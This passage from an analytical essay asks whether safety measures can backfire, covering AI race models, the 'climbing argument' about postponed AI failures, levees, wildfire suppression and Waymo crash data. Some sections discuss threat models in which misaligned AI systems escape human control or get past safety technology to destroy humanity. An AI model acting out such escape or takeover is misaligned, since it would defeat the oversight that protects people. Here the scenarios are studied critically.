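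*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies for computing power and finds that they often improve safety when given to a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often do harm when the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

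A little evidence comes from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that competition makes people take risks, but the experiment did not test how they respond when the technology becomes safer.

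Safety progress does not always make competing developers reckless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either exceeds it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold.

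In their formulas, whether firms race depends on how fast safety advances. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the chance of disaster above the threshold is a constant 0.3 per unit of time. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, but permanent pacing is not. If safety advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the reverse is true, because firms that pace themselves give up much less growth and are less tempted to race.

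But suppose safety still advances at nine-tenths of top speed and researchers reduce the danger above the threshold from 0.3 to 0.05. Racing is an equilibrium again, and permanent pacing is not. Two firms that had been running no risk would now keep racing, which would make an eventual disaster certain. As with the single lab, widening the safe range encourages restraint, but reducing the danger outside it encourages firms to leave it. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it does not cover the possibility that racing firms neglect safety research. *Against racing to AGI* argues that they would, and that faster development leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it.

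### A weak rule for only one company

A safety rule can also backfire by letting one company leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a specialized use, such as medicine. The first company invests in safety, and the second can then add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share, but each additional bit of safety costs more than the last.

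In their simplest example, with revenue split equally, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver a level of at least 0.49, the creator invests nothing because it knows the specialist will meet the requirement anyway. The specialist then does all the work and stops at 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38.

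The creator in this example is free-riding on the specialist, and no company is acting more boldly because it feels safer. *Notes on risk compensation* excludes a similar problem, in which a lab does less safety work because outsiders are doing more.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of their model, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached without regulation cannot backfire in this way. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without any rule. Each would have invested more even without a rule if it could have relied on the other to do the same.

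## Can preventing small failures make the eventual failure worse?

Safety work might also do harm without leading anyone to take more risk. If AI systems are growing more powerful anyway, a safety measure that only postpones a disaster means a more powerful system will cause it. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) build an argument on this idea in *AI Safety*. They present it as a puzzle in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is false.

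One argument starts with a rock climber who, you are certain, will fall before she reaches the top. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and break a few bones. If you give her the chalk, she will climb higher and may die when she falls, so you should refuse.

The argument about AI has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
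- **Getting worse:** the more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** you should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide a safety measure than if you don't.
- **Common decency:** you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

It follows that you shouldn't provide the safety measure. The argument only requires higher falls to be worse on average, so an occasional lucky landing wouldn't refute it.

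Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so an agent that deletes a company's files doesn't count. They also exempt safety measures that don't make anything more dangerous later, such as sterilising surgical instruments. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

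### Three invented stages

Suppose AI develops in three stages, and the first failure ends its development. That failure does 1 unit of harm at stage 1, 10 at stage 2 and 100 at stage 3. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent at each of the first two stages and failure at stage 3 is certain, then

**Expected harm = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 28**

If safety work cuts the chance of failure at each of the first two stages to 20 per cent, expected harm rises to 65.8, because the chance of reaching stage 3 rises from 25 to 64 per cent. The table compares this with two cases in which AI might get through stage 3 safely.

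| Chance of failure at each of stages 1 and 2 | Expected harm if stage 3 failure is certain | Expected harm if stage 3 has the same chance as the others | Expected harm if the stage 3 chance stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 35% | 44.9 | 17.4 | 23.8 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 14.6 | 33.8 |
| 10% | 82.0 | 9.1 | 41.5 |

If safety work lowers the chance of failure at each of the three stages from 50 to 20 per cent, expected harm falls from 15.5 to 14.6. A cut to 10 per cent reduces it to 9.1. But a smaller improvement can increase expected harm, which is higher at 35 per cent than at 50. The work reduces expected harm only if the chance of failure falls below about 23 per cent.

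The result in this example depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain, which means that nothing can help at stage 3. But safety work can also increase expected harm under a weaker premise. If the chance of failure at stage 3 stays at 50 per cent whatever people do earlier, cutting the chance at each earlier stage to 20 per cent more than doubles expected harm. To break even, the same safety work would also have to cut the chance at stage 3 to about 21 per cent.

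It therefore matters a lot whether today's safety work will help with much more powerful systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives some reasons for doubt. Some techniques may work only up to a certain level of capability, or stop working if capability jumps suddenly. Techniques that share a weakness may also fail together, so combining them may give less protection than it seems to.

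### Does a failure have to come?

Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the first premise optimists. They point out that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because the next disaster gets worse the longer it takes to arrive. They see three obstacles to improving safety that quickly.

One obstacle is bottlenecks. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and these can only be made so reliable. Another obstacle is the "perfection barrier". Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye with a dart, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random.

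Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if more powerful AI helps with safety too, and safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. The later this happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

These obstacles make perfect safety unlikely, but failure is not certain if the risk keeps falling fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. If the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance of a failure within a century, and one is bound to come eventually. But if the annual chance starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth every year, the chance that a failure ever comes is only about 18 per cent.

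Bottlenecks might stop the risk from falling below some minimum. If the risk stayed at a minimum of 0.1 per cent a year, failure would still be certain in the long run, but it would take a thousand years on average. Few people would reject a safety measure because of a failure that far off.

Published replies have focused on a companion paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, which uses the same three obstacles to argue that humans are unlikely to keep control of misaligned AI for thousands of years. Svarc objects that the paper does not support its claim that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply by defending several of their reasons for it, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. If Svarc is right, the claim that failure is certain loses one of its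 main supports, although people could still cause a disaster by misusing AI.

In a discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the climbing argument just assumes its conclusion. Another thought it overlooked the main safety measure some advocates want, a pause or halt to AI development. The second objection is a good one against applying the argument to all safety work, because a pause keeps the climber where she is and so does not lead to a higher fall. Cappelen and colleagues seem to mostly agree, since they list bans on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

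### Can people soften the fall?

A different reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation, is to accept that the climber will fall and put a net under her. For AI, this could mean limiting the damage a system can do when it fails.

They answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. Mitigation could also change when failures happen. In the three-stage example, a certain failure at stage 2 does 10 units of harm. An even chance of failing at stage 1 or stage 3 has an expected harm of 50.5, though the average stage is still 2. A measure that made the timing of failure less predictable could therefore do harm even if it didn't delay failure on average.

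But they also concede that handles fixed to the rock could be worth having even though the climber would fall from higher up, because she could grab one as she fell. In the example where safety work raises expected harm from 28 to 65.8, expected harm would return to 28 if the work also cut the harm from any failure by about 57 per cent, which is a large reduction but far from total. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends going further and designing systems without the points of hazard, an approach it says AI research neglects.

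### What happens after the first failure?

The three-stage example ends with the first failure. In reality, people might repair the damage and keep building more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues call replies that look beyond the first failure "holism". They illustrate one such reply with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you will have saved 2,000 lives. It would be absurd to let the village be destroyed just to make the first successful attack smaller.

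They reply that AI failures may affect one another. The decision becomes harder if the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

In the three-stage example, suppose that development continues after an early failure unless the failure shocks people into stopping for good, and that stage 3 will end in disaster if development reaches it. If early failures never lead people to stop, cutting the chance of failure at each early stage from 50 to 20 per cent lowers total expected harm from 105.5 to 102.2. If they always do, the same cut raises expected harm from 28 to 65.8, as before. Preventing early failures increases expected harm once each one has more than about a 5 per cent chance of stopping development.

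That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that stage 3 will be a disaster. If stage 3 has the same chance of failure as the other stages, and safety work reduces that chance from 50 to 20 per cent at all three, the work lowers expected harm no matter how likely an early failure is to stop development.

In a scenario from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody stops AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper recommends preparing to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for a ban on AI development, but it doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident spares its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban.

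Accidents don't reliably lead to bans. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it with a small change. The paper also notes that car crashes kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about 7 million, yet governments have not banned cars or everything that pollutes.

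Learning could even be a reason to use the chalk, since a climber may learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. This is one of their weaker replies, because it assumes that the climber learns nothing from one climb to the next.

The example also leaves out whatever good AI does before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that cures for diseases and other benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, but they think the reply depends on very speculative estimates. Their objection is fair for a catastrophe that ends humanity, but for a smaller one, the benefits of AI could matter as much as those of air travel.

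### Levees and the houses behind them

Levees are embankments that hold back small and medium floods but not the largest ones. People may build more on the land behind them because it seems safe. The American geographer Gilbert White warned about this for decades. The Association of State Floodplain Managers, in *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

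White later led a University of Chicago group that studied building on American flood plains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the country had spent $4 billion to reduce flood danger in the 21 years since 1936, yet the group found that average annual losses had kept rising.

More recent work has measured how much development levees attract. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimate that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without them. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, covers thousands of levee systems across the US. It found that after a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the land behind it than in the surrounding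 county. The researchers think regulation may have gradually reversed this.

Rules can also encourage building. An official from the US Army Corps of Engineers explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the standard for federal flood insurance, flood-plain management behind it stops. Developers can then build as though the flood plain no longer existed.

More building behind levees doesn't necessarily mean more total harm. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Mississippi in which levees increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them but reduced damage overall, preventing $51 million of it a year in the district studied. Pielke (2023) argues that floods threaten Americans and their economy far less than they did in the 1940s, though levees are only one possible reason.

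There is less evidence on deaths. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Population density grew faster in the better-protected areas, and death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in the less-protected areas. This is consistent with protection making people complacent, but four areas are too few to rule out other explanations.

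A levee is a good analogy for a safeguard that works only up to a certain level of capability. People may come to depend on AI systems because the safeguard has handled every problem so far, and a failure then does more damage. But unlike rivers, AI systems grow more powerful every year because engineers are improving them. Even the worst flood also affects a limited area, and hydrologists can use records of past floods to estimate the chance of another. Those estimates can be badly wrong, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

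### Fires that firefighters can't put out

Putting out a forest fire leaves wood and brush that can feed a later one. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) study a separate effect they call the suppression bias. Firefighters can put out most mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that still burn are mostly severe.

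Real landscapes where nobody fights fires are very rare, so Kreider and colleagues simulated fires under identical weather and fuel conditions and varied only how hard firefighters tried to put them out. Under the heaviest suppression, fires burned on average more than twice as large a share of their area at high severity as they did with no suppression. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought the fires. Among real fires in the US, the largest 1 per cent account for about 98 per cent of the area burned.

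Heavy suppression still reduced the total area burned, so these results don't mean that fighting fires increases total harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 fires are severe and firefighters put out 80 of the mild ones. The severe share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although there are still only 10 severe fires. Similarly, an AI safeguard that stopped only simple failures would make the average reported incident look worse, even if it hadn't caused any serious incidents.

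Fuel build-up is closer to the climbing argument, because it can make a later fire worse. Kreider and colleagues leave it out of their simulation, so they may underestimate the full effect of suppression. Other models give the opposite result. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of a Mediterranean landscape, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, and large fires accounted for a smaller share of that area.

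A small fire makes the next fire less dangerous even if nobody learns anything from it, because it burns fuel. A small AI failure leaves the system as powerful as it was, so it reduces later danger only if people respond to it.

Kreider and colleagues want firefighters to let mild fires burn where it is safe and concentrate on more intense ones that they can still control. In the simulation, this reduced the share of a fire that burned at high severity by about 15 to 17 per cent compared with no suppression. The equivalent for AI would be to put the most effort into preventing the worst failures, even if minor ones are easier to fix. This doesn't mean welcoming minor failures, since they don't reduce later danger as mild fires do.

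### Learning from near misses

Land managers also light small fires on purpose, under conditions they can control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends introducing controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the people and systems around an AI detect them and recover. It also recommends simple ways to report near misses, so that organisations don't wait for a severe failure before improving their controls. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical sectors already count near misses and other warning signs as incidents, and proposes a similar system for AI.

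If people can learn nearly as much from a near miss as from an accident, the case for letting small failures happen is much weaker. In the 2030 example, the safety technology could save the city and the near miss could still serve as a warning. *AI Survival Stories* allows that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban. For that to happen, investigators would have to find out how close the city came to destruction, and governments would have to take the finding seriously.

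So far, people learn less from AI incidents than they could. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines a public database of AI incidents and finds that most entries lack reports detailed enough to draw broad lessons from. Since the database began inviting responses to incidents, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received one.

People can also come to accept a risk because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers could follow all their safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, as organisations did before several past accidents. One of their cases is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and NASA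 came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

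## Do safer automated cars lead to more driving?

Companies that run driverless cars in the US must report their crashes to the federal government, so automated cars have a much fuller safety record than AI agents. Researchers can estimate how much safer some of these cars are and have some evidence on how much farther people would travel in them.

### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo, they had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 92 per cent reduction mentioned earlier is closer to the figure for crashes that cause serious injury or death, which is now 95 per cent.

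The safety gain depends on the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, about half the 169 expected at the human rate. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so some of these were probably other drivers running into a Waymo.

The human rates come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and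 colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used this approach.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which could explain part of the gain, but an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo suggests that this part is small. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also provides independent evidence in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, which Fitzgerald suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting.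 The researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to report, and counted only 64 driverless ones, so the results for single cities are uncertain. They could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals, which do not publish their mileage.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet, as Waymo acknowledges. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the US rate at 1.12 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the first half of 2026, or about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average car would have about a 1 in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death, and a fleet five times safer would still have nearly an even chance of at least one. The national rate also covers many roads unlike the city streets in Waymo's comparison.

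For now, Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### Lending people a chauffeur

A car that drives itself lets people work on the way, travel when they are tired and send the car out alone. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) simulated this by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. The chauffeurs drove the participants' own cars and could run errands without them. Total vehicle-miles were 83 per cent higher than in the weeks before and after, and 21 per cent of the increase was driving with only the chauffeur aboard. One retiree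 expected to be a poor subject because she mostly made short trips near home, but her car travel more than tripled. Participants hardly used transit even in normal weeks, so the experiment could not measure a shift away from it.

In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (2022), Harb, Malik and colleagues ran a larger version with 43 households around Sacramento. Vehicle-miles rose by 60 per cent. Empty trips made up 47.5 per cent of the added miles, largely because people sent the car home after it dropped them off and called it back later. Without the empty trips, the increase was 33 per cent. Transit trips fell by about 70 per cent, though only nine households had been using transit.

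Households that had relied least on cars roughly doubled their vehicle-miles, the largest change of any group, while car-dependent households added 27 per cent. Some of the extra travel was clearly valuable. One participant couldn't drive because of a disability and had depended on transit for every trip. With the chauffeur, their hour-long commute took half the time and they travelled much further to see people.

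The 60 per cent could be too high. Two-thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for automated cars, and some made unusual trips because they had the chauffeur for only a week or two. The increase drops to 44 per cent without trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region. A few dozen households are also too few to cause traffic jams, which would discourage some driving if everyone drove 60 per cent more. But the figure could also be too low, because 70 per cent of participants said they would have used a real automated car more. Some had avoided trips to spare the chauffeur.

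The chauffeurs mainly made travel more convenient, so most of the extra driving would probably occur even if automated cars were no safer than ordinary ones. That driving still offsets the safety gain, because people get the safety and the convenience in the same car. Safety matters more directly when regulators decide where companies may operate, so a good safety record can increase driving even if no passenger chooses a robotaxi for its safety. In August 2026, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) ruled on an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted as part of its expansion into more of the state.

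Forecasts of the extra driving vary widely. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (Taiebat, Stolper and Xu, 2019) uses a survey of 114,923 American households to estimate how driving responds to its cost in fuel and the traveller's time. They found that a 1 per cent fall in this cost leads to about 0.4 per cent more driving. They forecast that if everyone switched to private automated cars, the average household would drive 2 to 47 per cent more, depending on how far fuel and time costs fell. The Sacramento increase is above this range, but the model covers only miles that take up a traveller's time, so the fairer comparison is the 33 per cent increase without empty trips, which is within the range.

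Other models Harb and colleagues reviewed in 2018 predicted increases in driving of 4 to 90 per cent. The highest was for a simulated Lisbon with many single-passenger robotaxis. The average estimate Nordqvist describes, 5.95 per cent, is near the bottom of that range. These models rely on assumptions about how people will behave, so even a small experiment is useful.

### Miles with nobody aboard

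Waymo must report its trips and mileage to the California commission every quarter. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses the filings from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Passengers were aboard for only 53.6 per cent of those miles. The share rose from 36 per cent in the first month and levelled off at between 55 and 57 per cent from mid-2025. Trips averaged about 1.4 passengers throughout.

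More recently, the share of Waymo's miles driven without a passenger rose again, from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 per cent in the third. Hubbard (2026) reports this in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using the commission's data as compiled by the website Robotaxi Tracker. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter, 3 per cent fewer than in the second, but drove 33.3 million miles, 18 per cent more. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, or that a pause in freeway service may have left cars badly spread out. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether the rise will last.

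Abdelhalim told Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, that robotaxis must drive many empty miles to spread out from their depots, whereas human drivers start from homes around the city. Fleisher (2026), Waymo's policy development and research manager, replies in *Waymo Speaks* that roughly 40 per cent of ride-hailing miles are empty anyway, and that Waymo has good reason to reduce empty driving because it pays for each mile. Fleisher also expects fewer empty miles in a denser city such as New York, where the next passenger is usually closer.

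Waymo has an incentive to avoid empty miles, but it is weaker than it would be if the company also had to pay a driver for them. In the quarter when Fleisher was writing, the share of miles driven empty was well above 40 per cent. Fleisher proposes letting cars wait at the kerb between rides. In a model that Waymo commissioned from researchers at two Californian universities, this cut empty miles by more than 60 per cent. Cities would have to give up kerb space, and the result has not yet been tested on a real fleet.

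### Why count passenger-miles?

A crash rate per vehicle-mile measures the risk of moving a vehicle, whether or not anyone is in it. Suppose a bus with 20 passengers crashes four times as often per vehicle-mile as a car with one person inside. Per passenger-mile, meaning one person traveling one mile, the bus crashes a fifth as often as the car. Comparing ways of moving people requires the rate per passenger-mile.

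Waymo's cars carry about 0.75 passengers per vehicle-mile, calculated by multiplying the 53.6 per cent of miles with passengers by 1.4 passengers per trip. This is approximate because it applies a Californian average to all of Waymo's cities and ignores any link between trip length and group size. The table assumes that an ordinary car carries 1.5 people, including the driver.

| | Injury crashes per million vehicle-miles | People carried per vehicle-mile | Injury crashes per million passenger-miles |
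|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 3.77 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Counted this way, Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to about 64 per cent, mostly because of empty miles. David Zipper told Smith that these miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies. They weaken those claims, but Waymo's advantage remains large.

Transit is harder to compare because Waymo's figure counts crashes that hurt anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, while the transit figures count only injured passengers. USAFacts gives 54.3 passenger injuries per 100 million passenger-miles on buses in 2024 and 6.4 on trains, or about 0.5 and 0.06 per million, against Waymo's 0.9. The train rate is so low that trains are probably safer than robotaxis for injuries, but buses could be either safer or less safe.

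USAFacts' death rate for people in cars is about six times its rate for buses, so a robotaxi would need to cut the car's rate by 83 per cent to match buses. National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) gives a ratio of more than 20 over the previous decade, which would require a cut of over 95 per cent. Waymo might achieve a reduction in that range, but it hasn't driven far enough to show it. Fitzgerald's claim that transit is vastly safer than even automated cars therefore goes beyond the evidence. The tenfold difference in death rates that Fitzgerald cites is between transit riders and human drivers.

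### How much extra driving would cancel the gain?

Suppose automation cuts crashes per mile by a fraction *r*, and total driving is multiplied by *m*. The number of crashes is then (1 − *r*) × *m* times what it was before. It returns to the old level when

**(1 − *r*) × *m* = 1, or *m* = 1/(1 − *r*)**

People would therefore have to drive five times as much to cancel out an 80 per cent cut, roughly three times as much to cancel out IIHS's 68 per cent cut in police-reportable crashes, and twenty times as much to cancel out Waymo's 95 per cent cut in serious crashes.

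Waymo understates its case. It says total driving would have to rise by "over 80%" for crashes to increase, and calls that unrealistic. But if crashes per mile fell by 80 per cent, driving would have to rise by more than 400 per cent for crashes to increase. An 80 per cent rise in driving would still leave 64 per cent fewer crashes than before.

None of the experiments or forecasts comes close to the increase in driving that would cancel the safety gain. If every car in a city had Waymo's injury-crash rate and driving rose by 60 per cent, as it did in Sacramento, injury crashes would still fall by 71 per cent. The extra driving would cancel about 13 per cent of the expected reduction. Using IIHS's estimate for all police-reportable crashes, those crashes would fall by 49 per cent, and the extra driving would cancel 28 per cent of the expected reduction.

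These calculations assume that automated cars have replaced every human driver. While robotaxis are still a small part of traffic, their effect depends on which trips they replace. Robotaxis carry passengers for about 54 of every 100 miles they drive, and those 100 miles cause about as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. The service therefore reduces injury crashes if at least a third of its passenger trips replace private car trips of the same length. To reduce police-reportable crashes overall, that share would have to be about 60 per cent. Replacing a trip in a human-driven taxi prevents more crashes than replacing one in a private car, because the taxi would also have driven some miles empty. The public parts of the California filings don't show how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

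City crash totals can't yet answer the question either, because during the IIHS study people drove over 4,000 miles for every driverless mile Waymo drove in the same places. Still, if the measured safety gain holds, automated cars are unlikely to increase the total number of injury crashes. The gain may not carry over to snow, freeways or other companies' cars, and heavier traffic could change the crash rate itself. But the gain could shrink considerably before a plausible increase in driving would cancel it.

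### Harms that automation doesn't reduce

The formula is much less reassuring for harms that automation hardly reduces per mile. An automated car takes up about as much road as any other car, so for congestion *r* is close to zero, and almost any increase in driving worsens congestion. Energy use is in between. Taiebat and colleagues estimate that a 38 per cent fall in the cost of travel time would cause enough extra driving to cancel the energy saved by a 20 per cent improvement in fuel economy. They think net energy use could rise, especially among richer households.

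Waymo points to studies in which shared automated cars greatly reduce total driving. That reduction would require strangers to share rides, or cars to spend far less time empty, and Abdelhalim found little sign that passengers were becoming more willing to share. Robotaxis currently drive about 27 miles, on average, to move 20 people one mile. Private cars carrying 1.5 people each would drive about 13 miles, and a bus carrying all 20 would drive one. A city with automated cars could therefore have far fewer crashes but worse traffic than it has now, or than it would have had with more buses.

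## Can better cars push public transit into decline?

In the invented town, transit lost out because the council shelved a plan. Transit can also shrink without anyone deciding against it. If safer, more comfortable cars attract some of its passengers, the transit agency collects fewer fares and may run fewer trains. The remaining passengers wait longer, and some start driving too.

### Why passengers help each other

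A bus route can get better as more people use it, whereas a road gets slower. The economist Herbert Mohring explained why in *Optimization and Scale Economies in Urban Bus Transportation* (1972). If a bus comes every 20 minutes, passengers who turn up at random wait 10 minutes on average. If twice as many people ride and the agency runs twice as many buses, the average wait falls to 5 minutes. Each new passenger therefore makes the service slightly better for the others, which economists call the Mohring effect. It also works in reverse, so the service gets slightly worse with each passenger who leaves.

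How much worse depends on the agency. Suppose it runs *f* buses an hour at a cost of *c* each, for *R* passengers an hour who value their waiting time at *v* per hour. The average wait is half the gap between buses, or 1/(2*f*) hours, so

**Hourly cost to agency and passengers = *c* × *f* + *v* × *R*/(2*f*)**

This total is lowest when *f* = √(*vR*/2*c*), so the best frequency rises with the square root of ridership. If an agency following this rule lost half its passengers, it would run 29 per cent fewer buses and waits would grow by 41 per cent. If it instead cut service to keep its buses as full as before, it would halve the frequency and double the waits.

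### A corridor where better cars leave everyone worse off

The Downs–Thomson paradox, named after the economists Anthony Downs and J. Michael Thomson, combines this effect with traffic. Suppose a city widens a road that competes with a railway. Some rail passengers start driving, and traffic builds up on the wider road. With fewer passengers, the railway runs fewer trains. People stop switching only when driving is no better than taking the train. By then the train is worse than it was before the widening, so driving must be worse too.

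A better car can have the same effect as a wider road. Take a corridor with 10,000 commuters, of whom *x* thousand drive and the rest go by rail. In minutes,

**Cost of driving = 20 + 5*x* − *g***

**Cost of rail = 30 + 60/(10 − *x*)**

Each thousand drivers add 5 minutes of traffic. The value of the car's extra safety and comfort is *g*, measured in minutes, so someone who would accept a drive 6 minutes longer for them has a *g* of 6. The last term in the rail cost is the Mohring effect for an agency that runs trains in proportion to its passengers. It is 10 minutes with 6,000 passengers and 20 minutes with 3,000.

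| Value of the better car (*g*, minutes) | People driving | People on rail | Everyone's cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40 |
| 2 | 4,640 | 5,360 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 5,420 | 4,580 | 43.1 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0 | 64 |

At first, everyone's commute gradually worsens, reaching the equivalent of about 47 minutes as *g* approaches 5.4. Beyond that point, driving is better than rail for each commuter, however many others drive, so passengers keep switching until the trains are empty. Everyone then drives on a road that takes 70 minutes, and the cars' safety and comfort make up for only 6 of those minutes.

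If the novelty then wears off and *g* returns to 0, everyone still drives for 70 minutes, because a commuter who switched alone would find no trains running. If 2,000 people switched to rail together, their journey would take 60 minutes, the same as driving. Rail would become the better choice only if more than 2,000 switched. Others would then follow, and travel time in the corridor would return to 40 minutes.

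Improving the train has the opposite effect. With *g* at 0, shortening the train journey by 2 minutes would reduce everyone's cost, including drivers', to 37.1 minutes.

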